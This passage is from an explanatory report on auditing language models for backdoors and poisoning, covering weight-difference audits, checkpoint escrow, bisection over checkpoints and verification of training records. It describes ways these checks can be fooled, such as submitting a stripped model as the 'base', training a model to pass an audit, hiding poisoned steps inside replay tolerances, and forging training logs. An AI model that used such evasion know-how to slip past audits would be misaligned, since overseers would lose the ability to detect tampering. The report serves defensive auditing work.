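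The audit still worked in one case where Hurtado used the wrong reference, the raw pre-trained model instead of the chat model made from it. E₁ fell from 1.0 to 0.77, which was still high enough for detection. But the audit fails if someone deliberately submits an already stripped model as the "base". This makes both measurements look normal, requires no training, and worked in both cases Hurtado tried. The auditor should therefore never accept a copy of the base from the person who uploaded the suspect. Hurtado also trained one model to pass the audit, and it passed even though a safety classifier judged its answers to all 20 harmful test prompts unsafe.

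### Are the test models too easy?

Researchers planted nearly all the backdoors and hidden behaviours in these experiments by fine-tuning models on little else. Minder and colleagues, whose own method benefits from this, warn that such models may be unrealistically easy to read. When they mixed the planted material with an equal amount of ordinary web text, their agent no longer averaged above 2 out of 5 on any model. The broad training that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no readable trace.

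Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, examined the problem more systematically with 61 models. A "model organism" is a model with a deliberately planted behaviour. The researchers planted three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. The habits were still much easier for four tools to read after some training methods than after others. When the researchers worked a habit into the developer's original training data, which is closer to how a real fault might arise, it was often among the hardest to read. Habits picked up from another model's answers were generally harder still.

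AuditBench has the same weakness. Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours by training models on either documents describing them or example conversations, then trained the models not to admit to them. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest. Perplexity differencing almost reached the maximum score on models trained on documents. That score may be due as much to those models as to the method, and the method's developers suggest that a good test model shouldn't reveal its planted behaviour after three random words.

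Diff Mining can still detect a diluted behaviour, at least at the proportions Kocher and colleagues tested. They repeated the dilution experiment on models trained on false claims about baking. Diff Mining found more relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture, even with twice as much ordinary text as planted material.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that unrealistic training can also make a behaviour harder to read. Careless fine-tuning can damage a model's general abilities, and one common tool for translating activations into words worked better on less damaged models. Across 19 of the models from the study of Italian food and other habits, the tool's success correlated at +0.76 with the models' scores on a general knowledge test. Wang and colleagues recommend repairing the damage by averaging a test model's weights with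 those of its base, and advise against mixing in chat data arbitrarily.

Some real tampering is also narrow. Someone who downloads an open model, trains it on a few hundred poisoned examples and uploads the result has made a model much like these test models, and the methods should work about as well on it. The objection matters much more for a large developer's product. In the November comparison, Petrowitsch and colleagues tested only fine-tuning data in which 20% to 50% of the examples were poisoned. An attacker may need a far smaller share, as in Lamerton and Roger's experiment. The strongest directions in a large company's weight difference would mostly reflect its legitimate training, and a small backdoor could rank far below them. A clear lead in such a model is still worth investigating, but finding nothing is only weak evidence that the model is clean.

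### Limits of the base model

Comparing a suspect with its base model shows everything that changed, and most changes are innocent. Kocher and colleagues ran Diff Mining on a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning text from R1, and the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay", which reflect R1's reasoning style. Other results can look more sinister. In a perplexity differencing comparison of the chat version of Qwen3-4B with its base, many of the highest-ranked texts concerned Chinese law and politics. A political bias from post-training is worth knowing about, but the comparison doesn't show whether anyone intended it. Similarly, Petrowitsch and colleagues note that in their own test, an honest fine-tune about whales would probably rank the same words highly as the whale backdoor did.

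Some apparent differences aren't real. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that tools that learn a shared set of internal features for two models can wrongly report that a feature exists in only one of them. Even when the difference is real, the suspect may not use the feature to produce the behaviour. The review recommends treating each such difference as a hypothesis to test.

Comparing the suspect with its closest public ancestor excludes some of the innocent changes. If a vendor fine-tuned a published chat model, the auditor should use that chat model as the reference, not the raw pre-trained model behind it. A more distant ancestor can still work if the signal is strong enough. When Minder and colleagues compared ten models holding false beliefs with their raw pre-trained ancestors, their agent did about as well as with the chat versions, but an auditor can't count on a real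 fault being that obvious. A few clean fine-tunes of the same base, like the five that Khilar used, give a better idea of which changes are normal.

Outsiders often have no base model to compare with the suspect, because a developer that trains its own models may release only the finished version, or no weights at all. The developer will usually have suitable earlier versions, but an auditor who suspects the developer needs a reason to trust those versions.

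A base model also can't reveal a fault that it shares with the suspect. If the base's weights are B + F, where F is the fault, and fine-tuning adds a change C, the subtraction gives

(B + F + C) − (B + F) = C

and the fault drops out. The other comparisons have the same blind spot when both models behave alike. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the existing quirks of the public Llama model behind their main AuditBench results, so an investigator could find a real problem that nobody had planted. Comparing the suspect with that same Llama model would hide such a problem.

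## Using checkpoints held in escrow

Any developer that trains a large model has earlier versions of it, at least for a while, because developers save checkpoints regularly. Training runs often fail, and they can resume only from saved data. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3, 419 of them unexpected. Once training has moved on, the developer has little reason to keep old checkpoints. But an old checkpoint can be an excellent reference for an auditor, because it is an earlier version of the suspect model.

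The auditor also needs a reason to believe that the file is genuine. Escrow provides one by storing checkpoints so that the developer can't alter them alone. It works like this:

1. Before training starts, the developer and an outside body agree on a schedule of checkpoints.
2. At each scheduled point, the developer saves a checkpoint, computes its hash and sends the hash to the outside body straight away. The hash serves as a commitment to the file's contents.
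3. The developer hands the file to a custodian or keeps it under a joint lock. A joint lock can be encryption with a split key, so that the file opens only if both parties take part.
4. If a suspicion arises, the auditor opens the checkpoints saved before the suspected change, recomputes their hashes and uses the ones that match.

In a large run, each processor saves its own piece of the model, so the developer has to hash every piece and then hash the list of hashes. Each commitment can include the previous one, which fixes their order and stops anyone from inserting a checkpoint later. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system of this kind for checking fine-tuning done by an outside contractor. Hashing the training state added at most 0.74% to the time per step, and committing and saving it added at most another 0.20%. The test runs trained only a small set of added weights,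 so a full-sized run would have far more to hash.

### Finding when a behaviour appeared

Suppose the supplier-recommending model from the hospital example has a complete set of 64 checkpoints, evenly spaced through fine-tuning, and the last is the suspect itself. The base model named the firm in 8% of answers and the suspect names it in 30%. The auditor starts in the middle and asks checkpoint 32 the same 1,000 questions. It names the firm in 9% of answers, so the preference arose later. Checkpoint 48 names the firm in 29%, so the preference arose before that. Checkpoints 40, 36, 38 and 37 then give 29%, 9%, 28% and 10%. The preference arose between checkpoints 37 and 38, and the auditor needed only six tests to find out:

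number of tests = log₂(64) = 6

Doubling the number of checkpoints adds just one more test. The tests use only the model's answers, so the auditor can run them through an ordinary chat interface if the developer loads the right files.

Checkpoint 37 is now a much better reference than the base model. Only one sixty-fourth of the fine-tuning separates it from checkpoint 38, so the comparison excludes most of the innocent changes. If the developer fine-tuned on 640,000 examples, the auditor also has only 10,000 to read.

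Those 10,000 examples contain the cause only if the poison arrived all at once, for instance in a new batch of data or a swapped file. Developers usually shuffle training data, which would spread poisoned examples over all 64 intervals. The preference would then probably climb gradually, and the search would find only the point where it crossed the auditor's threshold. The auditor should therefore check the size of the jump. A rise from 10% to 28% in one interval suggests that the poison arrived all at once, while a steady climb suggests that it was present throughout.

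The search also assumes that the behaviour stays once it has appeared. If later training suppressed it and it then returned, the halving method could find the later appearance instead of the first, and the auditor would have to test all 64 checkpoints. A single wrong test result also sends the search into the wrong half. If each test is wrong 5% of the time, all six are right about 74% of the time. Testing each checkpoint three times and taking the majority result raises the chance that all six are right to about 96%, provided the errors are independent.

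Checkpoints from early in pre-training are harder to use, because a model that can't yet answer a purchasing question will show no preference for any supplier, whatever it has read. Halving also requires the auditor to know what behaviour to test for. An auditor who doesn't know can still compare each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, using the methods for comparing a suspect with its base, and look for an unusual change, but that takes up to 64 comparisons.

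### What storage costs

A model with one trillion weights, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes (TB). This copy is enough to question the model or compare its weights. To restart training from a checkpoint, the developer must also save the state of the optimizer, the program that sets how far to adjust each weight. The common optimizer Adam keeps two running averages for every weight and a more precise copy of the weight. Han and colleagues put the total at 14 bytes per weight, or 14 TB for this model. *LLMTailor* (2026) likewise puts a full checkpoint at at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model.

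The figure depends on the optimizer. Muon, a newer optimizer, keeps one number per weight. The weights and Muon's state together would need about 4 TB under the assumptions in *BitSparse* (2026), which concern memory during training. Restarting training faithfully also requires small items, including the position in the training data and the state of the random-number generator. Xia and colleagues warn that leaving these out can change the course of training even when the saved weights look right.

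Storage itself is cheap. AWS charges about $1 per TB per month for its slowest archive. At that price, storing 64 checkpoints costs about $1,500 a year for the weights alone, or about $10,600 with Adam's state included. Keeping the weights of all 64 but Adam's state for only every eighth costs about $2,700. AWS's ordinary storage, which gives immediate access, costs up to 23 times as much as the archive.

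Retrieving a 2 TB file from the archive at the slowest speed costs about $5, plus any charge for transferring it elsewhere, and typically takes up to 48 hours. Six retrievals in a row could take twelve days, so an auditor in a hurry would do better to request all 64 files at once for about $320.

Saving the model at every step would take far more storage. Banerjee and Aarne describe a complete history that might include, for each step, the weights before and after, the optimizer state, the settings, the random seeds and the batch of data. They expect this to create major storage bottlenecks. At 14 TB per step, a run of 100,000 steps would produce 1.4 million TB, which would cost about $1.4 million a month to archive. The computers would also have to write 14 TB every time they updated the model.

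A developer can commit to far more checkpoints than it keeps. In *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying training, the developer hashes all the checkpoints from one pass through the data into a single published value. A random draw then selects which stretches of training to keep. The randomness is generated only after the value is published, so nobody can prepare only the checkpoints that will be kept. The developer can delete the rest, and never has to store more than one pass of checkpoints plus the stretches already drawn. But an auditor searching through the checkpoints might want a deleted one, and would then have a wider interval of training to examine.

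### Who should hold the files

Once an outside body has the file's hash, a custodian can't change the file unnoticed. The remaining risks are that the file will no longer exist when an auditor needs it, or that somebody will steal it before then.

| Custodian | Risk of theft | What the auditor must trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | High if it holds many companies' models in one place | Its security and freedom from political pressure | A secure facility and specialist staff |
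| Audit firm | A new copy, probably with weaker security than the developer's | Its independence from the client that pays it | Similar, for each firm |
| Cloud provider | Lower if the model already runs there | Its willingness to refuse a large customer | Storage and retrieval fees |
| Developer with proof of retention | No new copy | That the registered file was the real model | Storage and regular checks |

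Theft is the strongest objection to outside custody. Anyone who steals a late checkpoint has nearly the finished product, and a thief who also gets the optimizer state can continue training it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept in *Frontier AI Auditing* that deeper access could expose valuable or security-critical material to leaks, theft and sabotage. They suggest that auditors work on the developer's premises or in protected computing environments. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested one such environment, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

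Who should hold the checkpoints depends on whom the auditor suspects. If the suspect is a single engineer, it may be enough for another department to store the files and an outsider to hold the hashes. That isn't enough if the suspects are the company's leaders, because they could order the files deleted. The deletion would look bad for them, but the auditor would still have no reference model. A reasonable compromise is to store an encrypted copy with a cloud provider and split the key between the developer and an independent body. A thief would then need the file and both parts of the key. The developer could still refuse to supply its part, so the escrow agreement should specify when it must, or allow a court or regulator to hold a copy of that part.

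### Proving that a file still exists

A developer that keeps its own checkpoints can use a proof of retrievability, also called a proof of retention, to show that it hasn't deleted them. It first adds error-correcting data, so that the whole file can be rebuilt if a small part is lost, and cuts the result into blocks. It then builds a Merkle tree by hashing every block, hashing the hashes in pairs, and repeating until a single value is left. It registers that value with an outsider.

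Every month, say, the outsider names some blocks at random. The developer returns those blocks with the few hashes needed to recompute the registered value. A 2 TB file has about 500 million blocks of 4 kilobytes, and each block needs only 29 accompanying hashes. If the developer has lost a share f of the blocks, the chance that n random requests hit at least one missing block is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the blocks are missing, 300 requests detect the loss about 95% of the time and show the outsider about 1.2 megabytes of the model. More elaborate versions return a short calculated answer and reveal nothing about the contents.

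The proof shows only that the developer still has the file it registered. The developer could pass every check with 2 TB of zeros or, more plausibly, with a clean model prepared for the purpose. An independent examiner therefore has to inspect the file when the developer registers it. For the released version, the examiner can load the file and check that it is the model on the company's servers. No public service runs the intermediate checkpoints, so the examiner has to check in some other way that each one follows from the last, such as by repeating part of the training.

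### Chips that record the weights

An early proposal, in Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), took the choice of checkpoints away from the developer. It aimed to let governments verify that large training runs follow rules. At random moments, built-in software would briefly stop a chip and copy the part of the model in its memory to the developer's own storage. The software would also keep a hash of the copy on the chip or send one to a server that the inspectors trust. The timing had to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could load fake weights just before each copy.

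Inspectors would later visit a sample of the chips, check them for physical tampering and read the hashes. The developer would have to produce a training record that accounted for each hash. In Shavit's example, each chip makes a copy once every ten days on average. If an owner had 100,000 chips, inspectors would need to examine about 770 a year to have a 90% chance of catching a forbidden training run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end.

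Such hashes would make it much harder to pass off false checkpoints to an auditor looking for a backdoor. A run on 10,000 chips would leave about 1,000 hashed fragments a day, and the deposited checkpoints would have to be consistent with all of them. But Shavit presented the design as a list of problems to solve. The software would have to find the weights in memory and distinguish AI training from other work, such as climate modelling. Many chips already sold lacked the necessary security features, and nobody had a proven way to detect a forged training record.

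In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues still described privacy-preserving checks built into chips as a technical direction. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a later working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a design that needs no new chips. Cankaya notes that AI hardware takes years to develop and that nobody can yet prove an advanced chip free of hidden sabotage, and proposes attaching simple recording devices to the network cables of existing data centres. The developer keeps the recorded data, the inspectors receive only signed hashes, and the two sides later open a random sample of the data in a sealed environment. The paper's example rules for an international agreement include a duty to commit every checkpoint to at least one independent body without revealing it. The design is a draft, and Cankaya asks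 readers to find its mistakes.

### What developers keep today

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases, and of every model it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons were users' attachment to old models, research, the models' possible welfare and their behaviour when facing replacement, which have little to do with backdoors. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, considered this more than any other AI laboratory had done. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

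An auditor could use an old release as a reference for a newer one. However, Anthropic's promise to preserve weights doesn't mention checkpoints from the middle of training, published hashes or outside checks. If a fault arose while Anthropic was training a model, the preserved weights would contain it, and the promise alone would not give the auditor a version from before the fault.

A company can meet a legal duty to keep documents after deleting every checkpoint, because the duty covers only descriptions of the model, test results and perhaps logs. For example, Article 18 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation, quality-management records and certain other papers available to authorities for ten years, but it does not list weights. An auditor can learn from documents when the training data changed, but needs a checkpoint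 to ask the earlier model 1,000 purchasing questions. An auditor who hopes to rely on a retention law should check whether it covers weights.

Brundage and colleagues describe the access that auditors of leading AI companies should have at four increasing levels of assurance. Even at the lowest level, auditors can query several checkpoints or variants of a model through an interface, and the wider list of useful materials includes checkpoint histories. With that access, an auditor could run the six-test search if the developer had kept the checkpoints and loaded the right ones. At the lowest level, auditors take most of what the company tells them on trust, so they could not detect deliberate concealment. The third level adds full access to all models and cryptographic evidence of how the company trained them, but Brundage and colleagues judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

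An audit at the lowest level would cost an estimated $300,000 to $600,000, and one at the second level $1 million or more. Storing 64 full checkpoints is cheap by comparison, at $10,600 a year, but the security and staff needed to guard them would cost much more than the storage.

### How escrow can fail

If somebody tampered with the model before the first deposit, every checkpoint has the fault. If the auditor can test for the faulty behaviour, this shows quickly, because even the earliest usable checkpoint fails. The remedy is to deposit the starting point as well. For a model trained from scratch, Shavit suggests generating the random starting weights from a short seed with a publicly known method, so that inspectors can later confirm the weights were random. For a fine-tuned model, the starting point is the base model, whose hash the auditor can compare with that of a public copy. If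 the fault is a backdoor with an unknown trigger, all the versions may look normal and the early tampering may never show.

The hash exposes a substitute file if the swap happened after the commitment, but not if the developer or an insider made the swap before it. Crude tampering may still show in the records, because developers normally log how well each checkpoint predicts text, and Banerjee and Aarne note that a sudden drop in performance stands out. A careful substitute would perform normally, so the records wouldn't reveal it. Zhu and colleagues' ancestry test would detect the substitute if it was trained from different random starting weights, but not if it branched off from the real training run.

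An auditor can easily spot a missing deposit if the schedule was agreed in advance, but could miss a hidden branch. The developer could run the last stage of training twice, deposit the checkpoints from the clean run and release the model from the other. Brundage and colleagues call the general difficulty of confirming that a company has left out nothing important the completeness problem. The last stage needs the closest watch because repeating all of pre-training would be very expensive, while repeating a short fine-tuning run would not. The agreement should make the released model the final deposit, and the auditor should check it against the weights on the servers. A developer who had deposited clean checkpoints would then have to switch to the other run somewhere in the escrowed series, where the auditor may see an unexplained jump. The custodian can also demand extra checkpoints at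 random moments, so a cheating developer would need a convincing decoy ready at all times.

Copying a checkpoint doesn't change its hash, so checking the files won't reveal a theft. The first sign may be an odd entry in the custodian's access log, or a suspiciously capable model from an unknown company. If that model's weights are available, the ancestry test could link it to the stolen checkpoint. But if several custodians held identical copies, the test would not show whose copy was stolen.

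## Checking the developer's record of training and data

A matching hash confirms that an escrowed checkpoint is the file the developer deposited, but it doesn't show how the developer made it. For that, the auditor needs the training record, which includes the data in the order of use, the settings and the saved checkpoints. With a genuine record, the auditor can see which text went into a checkpoint and therefore where to look for poison. The developer wrote the record, though, and could have left the poison out. Repeating all of the training would expose the omission but take as much computation as the original run, so researchers have looked for checks that require less.

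### Replaying part of the run

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, introduced a check that replays short stretches of training. They wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a model and to catch hired computers that returned wrong results. The developer saves a checkpoint every so many steps and notes which examples went into each batch. The verifier loads one checkpoint, trains on the recorded batches up to the next one, and accepts the stretch if

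‖replayed weights − recorded weights‖ < δ

When the verifier replays a training step, the resulting weights rarely match the developer's recorded weights exactly, because processors round and add numbers in slightly different ways. The tolerance δ, the largest difference the verifier accepts, must exceed this noise but be much smaller than the distance between two separate training runs. To save money, the verifier replays only the few largest updates from each pass through the data, on the theory that a fake record must contain some large updates.

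The scheme's security depended on an argument by Jia and colleagues that a thief who had a finished model but no record would have to work backwards from the final weights, which takes at least as much computing as training does. Later work contradicted this. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), whose team included all seven of the scheme's inventors, produced fake records that passed verification and took a fraction of the computing that earlier fakes had needed. Forgers could exploit the tolerance, and nobody understood training noise well enough to set it optimally. The rule for choosing updates also let a forger influence which ones the verifier would check. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody could prove such a scheme secure without solving open problems in the theory of deep learning.

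The cost of faking a training record offers little protection against a backdoor, because a developer with something to hide might spend more on a fake record than on honest training. The developer also has a real training run to start from and needs to falsify only a small part of it.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much tampering a verifier's tolerance can let through. In the test, a dishonest contractor fine-tunes a model and adds to each update a small push towards chosen wrong answers, as strong as the verifier's check allows. Without any check, the push changed 86% of the targeted answers from Qwen3-4B. With a check on the distance between weights, it changed none of them if the verifier compared the weights after every step, 31% if it compared them every 400 steps, and all of them at 2,000 steps. The tolerance has to be larger over longer stretches because more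 noise builds up even in honest training. Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the tampering. In a longer run in which the push changed all ten targeted answers, the model's accuracy moved by only 0.024 percentage points.

The remedy is to compare gradients, the adjustments that training calculates for each weight. The verifier replays a stretch of training, then calculates the gradient on the same batch of data at both the replayed and the recorded end point. It sorts the differences between the two gradients by size and checks each percentile against a limit, set at three times the largest difference found at that percentile in honest replays on ten kinds of processor to leave a safety margin. Under this check, the push changed no targeted answers, even over stretches of 2,000 steps. Having five verifiers each replay a random 5% of the run added 14.3% to the computing required.

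Su and colleagues deter cheating partly by requiring a deposit, which a contractor loses by failing the audit. By their formula, if an audit has a 5% chance of catching the tampering and the backdoor is worth $1 million to the contractor, the deposit has to exceed about $21 million. The deposit may deter a contractor from skipping work, but it probably won't deter an intelligence service. The method also requires most verifiers to be honest, and it doesn't cover attacks on the optimizer's saved state.

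Checking training statistics without the replays doesn't work. *SciCheck* logged figures such as the size and spread of the gradient at every step. When a forger stopped training early and filled in the rest of the log with slightly altered copies of earlier figures, no statistical detector could reliably distinguish the fake run from an honest one. The best detector rated the fake run as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

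### Testing what a model has just read

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set a harder goal. They define a proof of training data as any procedure by which a developer can convince an auditor which data produced a set of weights. With high probability, the procedure must accept an honest record and reject one that names different data, even if the forger can do more computing than the training took. They offer a set of practical tests but don't claim to have reached this goal.

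Like the data-order test for finding a suspect's base model, the main test relies on models remembering recent training text best. For a passage d,

memorization(d) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

where loss measures how badly the model predicts the text. Suppose the average loss on held-out text is 3.2 at three checkpoints in a row, and the loss on one passage is 3.2, then 3.0, then 3.1. Its memorization is 0, then 0.2, then 0.1, so the model probably read it between the first and second of these checkpoints. If the record puts it somewhere else, the auditor has a reason to replay that stretch. One passage is too noisy to rely on, so the auditor averages over a sample. In most of the experiments, 1% of the data was enough.

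A forger might train on poisoned data and then search for an innocent dataset that would have led to the same weights. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues make the developer derive both the random starting weights and the order of the data from one seed:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the documents, and r is a short random number the developer picks. Changing one letter of one document changes the seed, which reshuffles the whole dataset. If the forger replaces a poisoned document with a harmless one, the new order no longer fits the pattern of memorization in the checkpoints.

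In experiments on GPT-2, with 124 million weights, the tests detected a record that joined two different training runs and another in which some checkpoints were only averages of others. They also detected when as little as 5% of the data in a segment of training was left out. The tests took about 1.3% as much compute as training, not counting replays. Memorization also appeared in Pythia models with up to a billion weights, and it was clearer in the larger ones.

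A backdoor usually involves adding data, and the auditor can't test a model's memory of text the developer hasn't declared. When Choi and colleagues secretly added code amounting to 5% of the data in one stretch of training, the memorization test didn't detect it. But the weights had moved unusually far in that stretch, and a replay confirmed the tampering. They acknowledge that a modest addition to a few stretches would escape detection and that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors. In other research, 250 documents were enough to poison a model, and that would be a very small addition. The defence based on data order also fails for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored attempts, because the developer can't hash data that doesn't exist yet.

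### Checking each step as it happens

Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, designed Proof-of-Training-Steps to catch poisoning at the training step where it occurs. The method suits a team in which a supervisor doesn't fully trust an engineer. After each step, the engineer hands over the new weights and the batch of data. The supervisor repeats the step from the old weights for only the last layer or layers, then compares the result with the engineer's.

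Leaving out the early layers doesn't affect the check of a single step, because each layer's update depends on the weights before that step. An honest engineer's last layer should therefore match the supervisor's, apart from rounding. Leaving out these layers also makes the check up to three times as fast as the training step. The shortcut stops working over several steps, because the early layers change in the real run but the supervisor keeps them fixed. Detection got worse when Seddik and colleagues tried to check two to four steps at once.

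The tests covered four models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. In each test, an engineer reported training on a clean batch but used a partly poisoned one. Checking the last layer alone exposed the switch in most of the models when 10% of the batch was poisoned. For Llama 3.2 1B, this check required 50% of the batch to be poisoned, but checking a few more layers lowered that threshold. When the engineer secretly ran up to three extra poisoned steps, the mismatch grew more than threefold, making the tampering easier to detect.

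Checking every step this way takes about 30% as much computation as training. The supervisor also needs the same hardware as the engineer, and the method doesn't suit LoRA, a common and efficient kind of fine-tuning that doesn't change the checked layers. A possibly more serious gap is that an engineer who knows which layers the supervisor checks could give those layers the honest update and tamper only with the earlier ones. The supervisor would accept the result and use the altered weights as the starting point for the next check. Seddik and colleagues did not test that attack.

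### Training Witnesses

The most developed of these systems is from September 2026. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, set out to help machine learning researchers trust each other's results without repeating each other's training runs. Their system runs beside the training program and writes a record as training proceeds. At each step:

1. The system records short fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer state, along with hashes of the batch of data.
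2. The trainer carries out the update, and the system records fingerprints of the result.
3. A pseudo-random number, calculated from the entries so far, decides whether to check the step. In the tests, this happened to 1% of steps.
4. For a chosen step, the system restores the old state, runs the declared update again and compares the results.
5. The system adds the hash of the previous entry, signs the new one and discards the signing key.

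Step 5 makes the record a hash chain. If the trainer alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one in the next entry, and the trainer can't sign a replacement because the key is gone. Step 2 comes before step 3 so that the trainer commits to a result before finding out whether the system will check it. The replay runs on the same machine moments later, so the developer doesn't have to store every checkpoint, and differences between processors hardly matter.

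Hashing all the weights at every step would be slow, so the system first shrinks each weight matrix by multiplying it by a fixed random matrix. This is called a projection. Take a row of three weights, (3, 3, 0), and a single projection direction, (1/3, 2/3, 2/3). The projection is

3 × 1/3 + 3 × 2/3 + 0 × 2/3 = 3

If someone changes the first weight to 6, the projection becomes 4, which reveals the change. To hide a change, they have to adjust at least two weights so that the effects cancel. The row (5, 2, 0), for example, also gives 3. In general, if the system takes l projections of each row, someone has to alter at least l + 1 of the row's weights to hide a change.

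To verify the record, an auditor needs the starting weights and optimizer state, the finished model, a hash of the declared training program and a one-time number that identifies the run. The system generates this number at random. The auditor allows only one attempt per number and counts an abandoned run as a failure, because otherwise a dishonest developer could keep restarting until the random checks missed every false step. Large training runs often crash, so a developer would also need a way to resume one without appearing to start again. The auditor doesn't have to repeat any training and can read the record as a stream, without storing it all. To confirm what the data were, the auditor also needs the declared text, so that they can hash it and look for the hashes in the record.

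Liu and Sharma measured the extra training time and memory on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

They then swapped, added and removed training text, spreading the changes evenly through the run. The system checked 1% of updates and detected the tampering almost every time once the amount of altered text reached levels that other researchers have found are enough for poisoning. It detected tampering more often than the memorization test of Choi and colleagues, which could not reliably detect added text. It was also much faster than a method that copies the full training state and replays random steps.

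All of this depends on the program that keeps the record, which runs on a computer where the trainer controls the memory, the storage and the training script. Liu and Sharma scramble part of the program and assume that the trainer can't imitate it, extract its code or modify it without spoiling the record. To test this, they gave the package to an AI agent and told it to produce a false record that would pass, but it had not succeeded after eight hours. They don't present this as a professional security audit, and it is weak evidence that the program would withstand a large developer with skilled engineers and months to spare. Their formal proofs also allow a zero-knowledge program in place of the scrambled one, though it would run more slowly.

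### How many false steps a random check will catch

Suppose the system replays each step with probability p, and k of the steps are false. One false step escapes with probability 1 − p. If the system decides about each step independently, all k escape with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The table shows what this means when the system replays 1% of steps, and how many it must replay for a 99% chance of catching the cheat.

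| False steps | Chance of catching at least one at p = 1% | Share of steps to replay for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99% |
| 10 | about 10% | about 37% |
| 100 | about 63% | about 4.5% |
| 459 | 99% | 1% |

The formula doesn't depend on the length of the run. In a run of a million steps, 459 false ones are less than 0.05%, and the system still almost certainly catches at least one. So random checks work very well against anyone who has to cheat repeatedly, such as a contractor who saves money by skipping work.

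Spot checks of randomly chosen training steps work badly against tampering confined to a few steps. If an auditor checks 1% of the steps and an attacker has hidden 250 poisoned documents in 250 different steps, the chance of detection is about 92%, but it falls to 1% if the documents are all in one batch. At 1,000 tokens each, they would fill about half of one batch in the GPT-2 run that Choi and colleagues used. Later training might erase what the model learned in a single step, but the attacker could choose one of the last steps. In the one-step tests by Seddik and colleagues, a batch with 10% poisoned examples made Llama 3.2 1B refuse 56.4% of harmless requests that contained the trigger and only 7.7% of those without it. The results varied a lot between runs.

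The formula also assumes that a replay always exposes a false step and that the cheat can't predict the draw. *SciCheck* tested a similar rule on small models by replaying ten random stretches of runs in which the forger had made up the last 10%. The formula predicted that at most 35% of the fakes would pass, and between 31% and 49% did. Most of the excess was due to chance, but one fake passed because training had stopped partway through a chosen stretch and the tolerance was loose enough to accept that stretch. The second assumption can fail if the verifier announces the ten stretches one at a time, because a cheat who has seen the tenth knows that the rest of the run is safe to falsify. Liu and Sharma avoid this by deciding separately whether to check each step.

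The system takes the weight projection, a fingerprint of the model's weights, before and after every step, including the 99% it never replays. If someone edits the weights or runs an undeclared update between two steps, the fingerprint at the start of the next step won't match the one at the end of the last. Even a single edit is therefore likely to show, however rarely the system replays steps. But the projection can't expose a recorded step that used the wrong data, because the system would just fingerprint the poisoned result. Only a replay would reveal the difference.

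A careful attacker might also look for an edit that leaves the projection unchanged. The mathematical guarantee against this is very weak. If the system took 205 projections of a row of 2,048 weights, a hidden edit would need to alter only 206 weights. A replay also compares one random weight exactly, but in a model of 2 billion weights, that check would hit an altered one only about once in ten million replays. The experiments are more encouraging. When Liu and Sharma tried to alter a finished model of 100 million weights without disturbing its projection, they could not change its answers on the targeted text much without also damaging its ordinary predictions.

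An auditor who suspects a particular part of the run can check that part instead of choosing steps at random. In the hospital example, the preference for one supplier appeared between checkpoints 37 and 38. With the full training state from checkpoint 37 and the recorded batches, the auditor can replay every step in that interval using one sixty-fourth of the compute that the fine-tuning took. This would reveal even one false step, provided that the replay is accurate enough to distinguish it from rounding. The auditor can also recompute the projections from the escrowed file to confirm that the file contains the model from that point in the run.

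### What a verified record proves

If a record passes these checks, the checkpoint very probably came from the declared starting weights, training program and data, except perhaps for a few falsified training steps. The starting weights need a separate investigation because Liu and Sharma make no claim about them, and an honest record of fine-tuning would pass even if the base model had a backdoor. The training program also needs checking because somebody could hide data inside it. Liu and Sharma's system measures the program's size to limit how much data it could hide.

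A record also can't show that the declared data were harmless. If a developer unknowingly collects a poisoned web page and trains on it, an accurate record includes that page, and every replay matches. The same happens if an employee adds poisoned examples to the official dataset before anyone hashes it.

The auditor gains a trustworthy list of texts to examine. If someone later discovers that a website was poisoned, the auditor can hash its pages to check whether the model was trained on them, and at which step. The last checkpoint before that step is a good candidate for a reference model. However, the search finds only exact copies of text that somebody already suspects.

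## Repeating the training run exactly

Most of the replays described so far accept a near match, and a dishonest trainer can hide changes inside the permitted difference. If a repeat gave bit-for-bit identical weights, an auditor could allow no difference and just compare two hashes. But two runs with the same data, settings and random seed seldom end with the same weights. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), for example, reports in *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* that it retrained its open model, OLMo 2 1B, for 37,000 steps from the original starting weights, and that the new checkpoints did not exactly match the old ones.

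### Why the same recipe gives different weights

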